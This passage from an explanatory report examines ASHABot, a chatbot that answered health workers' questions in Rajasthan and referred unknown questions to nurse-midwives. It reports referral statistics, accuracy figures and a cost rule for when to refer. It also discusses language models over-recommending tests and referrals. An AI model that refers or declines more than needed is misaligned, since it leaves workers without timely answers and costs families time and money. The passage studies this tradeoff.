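Referral also requires someone to answer. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that passed questions to people in Rajasthan, India. Its users were 20 ASHA workers, CHWs with three to four weeks' initial training. The experts were 15 auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise such workers and have 18 months' training. Both groups used the bot in Hindi on WhatsApp for 107 days in 2024.

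The bot searched a library of government guidelines and training handbooks, and GPT-4 wrote an answer from what it found. If the bot found no answer, it told the worker so and sent the question to several nurse-midwives. Once at least three had given a relevant answer, software combined the replies and returned the most common one. If there were too few replies or a tie, it asked more people. Doctors then approved additions to the library so that the bot could answer the question next time.

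Very few questions made it through this process.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Clinical questions from ASHA workers | 1,612 |
| "I don't know" replies from the bot | 264 |
| Prompts to nurse-midwives | 6,915 |
| Prompts they accepted | 1,491 |
| Messages they sent | 788 |
| Questions that got a consensus answer | 19 |

The bot declined to answer 16.4% of clinical questions, and about 93% of those never got a consensus answer. The other 19 took an average of 58.6 hours to get one, and by then the workers had typically found an answer elsewhere.

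The burden on the nurse-midwives explains much of this. Each received an average of 461 prompts, or more than four a day, and answering them was unpaid work on top of their normal duties. Some complained that the questions were too basic. Others ignored questions they couldn't answer because they feared people would judge them for not knowing. Some questions also left out details the nurse-midwives needed to answer safely, such as whether a dose was for the mother or the newborn, and the bot gave them no way to ask.

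Requiring several matching answers multiplied the nurse-midwives' work. The bot sent about 26 prompts for each declined question to a group of only 15 nurse-midwives, so some must have received prompts about the same question more than once. If it had sent each question to only one person, each nurse-midwife would have received about 18 over the whole period, or one every six days.

Nurse-midwives can be wrong too, which was a good reason to want several opinions. In one case, the bot correctly recommended taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, but the ASHA worker believed they should be taken at night after food. She asked her nurse-midwife, who agreed with her. A compromise would be to let one person answer questions about local services and send medical questions to a doctor. Paying for an on-call shift and allowing one follow-up question would probably help more than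 sending reminders.

The bot also declined many questions because of transcription and translation errors rather than a lack of medical knowledge. In a pilot with 374 questions, it answered "I don't know" 75 times, mainly because of these errors. For instance, it translated "ASHA" as "hope", its meaning in Hindi. If the worker can correct the text, no nurse-midwife needs to see such a question. The bot began displaying its transcription so that workers could rephrase.

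Real gaps in the library were often easy to fill. Before the pilot, the team tested the bot on 197 questions that ASHA workers frequently asked. It could not answer 76, mostly because the documents didn't cover the subject, so the team added material. Filling common gaps in advance takes much less staff time than referring the same question every week, though someone has to remove local information when it goes out of date.

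In the pilot, the bot's coverage was 80%. Field staff judged nine of its 299 answers (3%) inaccurate and another 17 incomplete, for a combined error rate of 9%. Two doctors who graded separate samples gave average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%. These results suggest that restricting a bot to approved documents can keep errors fairly low, although no separate results were reported for local questions.

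ASHA workers trusted the bot more because it sometimes answered "I don't know", and over time they checked its answers less. Checking less is reasonable if the bot catches most of its weak answers. But if it behaves like the service in the worked example, workers will also trust the weak local answers it misses.

### When no expert is nearby

When the bot said "I don't know", ASHA workers took urgent questions to a handbook, a nurse-midwife or a doctor, and usually gave up on questions they were only curious about. One worker asked the bot three times which hospitals offered free treatment under a government scheme, then sent her patients to the two she already knew. Abstention was fairly safe for these workers because most had other sources, but a farmer with a basic phone and no extension worker may have none.

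A simple rule shows how much this matters. A service should refer a question when:

**Chance of a wrong answer × harm from a wrong answer > harm from referring**

Suppose a wrong answer does 10 units of harm. If a nurse can reply within minutes, referral might do half a unit of harm, so the service should refer any question the model has more than a 5% chance of getting wrong. If the reply will take two days or never come, referral might do four units of harm, and the threshold rises to 40%. These numbers are invented, and the harm from a wrong answer also varies, but the same threshold can't suit both places.

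Excessive referral also does harm. An unnecessary trip to a clinic can cost a family a day's wages and leave staff less time for sick children. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to recommend more tests and referrals than the doctors treating the patients, which substantially raises projected costs. A model can therefore be overconfident about local facts and too cautious about ordinary illness, and a single threshold will not fix both.

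Experts should also label a sample of referred questions to find out how many the model could have answered. In the worked example, it could have answered 85 of the 150. A service should track the number of these unnecessary referrals and the share of all referrals that someone answers in time. When ASHABot referred a worker's question, the worker had only about a 7% chance of getting an answer through the referral system.

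Often the best reply is partial. For the two-year-old with watery diarrhoea, the model can give the general advice immediately, including the danger signs that mean the child needs care at once. It can then state that it has no information on which clinic is open or whether the road is passable, and give the CHW a number to call. If nobody answers, the CHW still has the advice that doesn't depend on local conditions.
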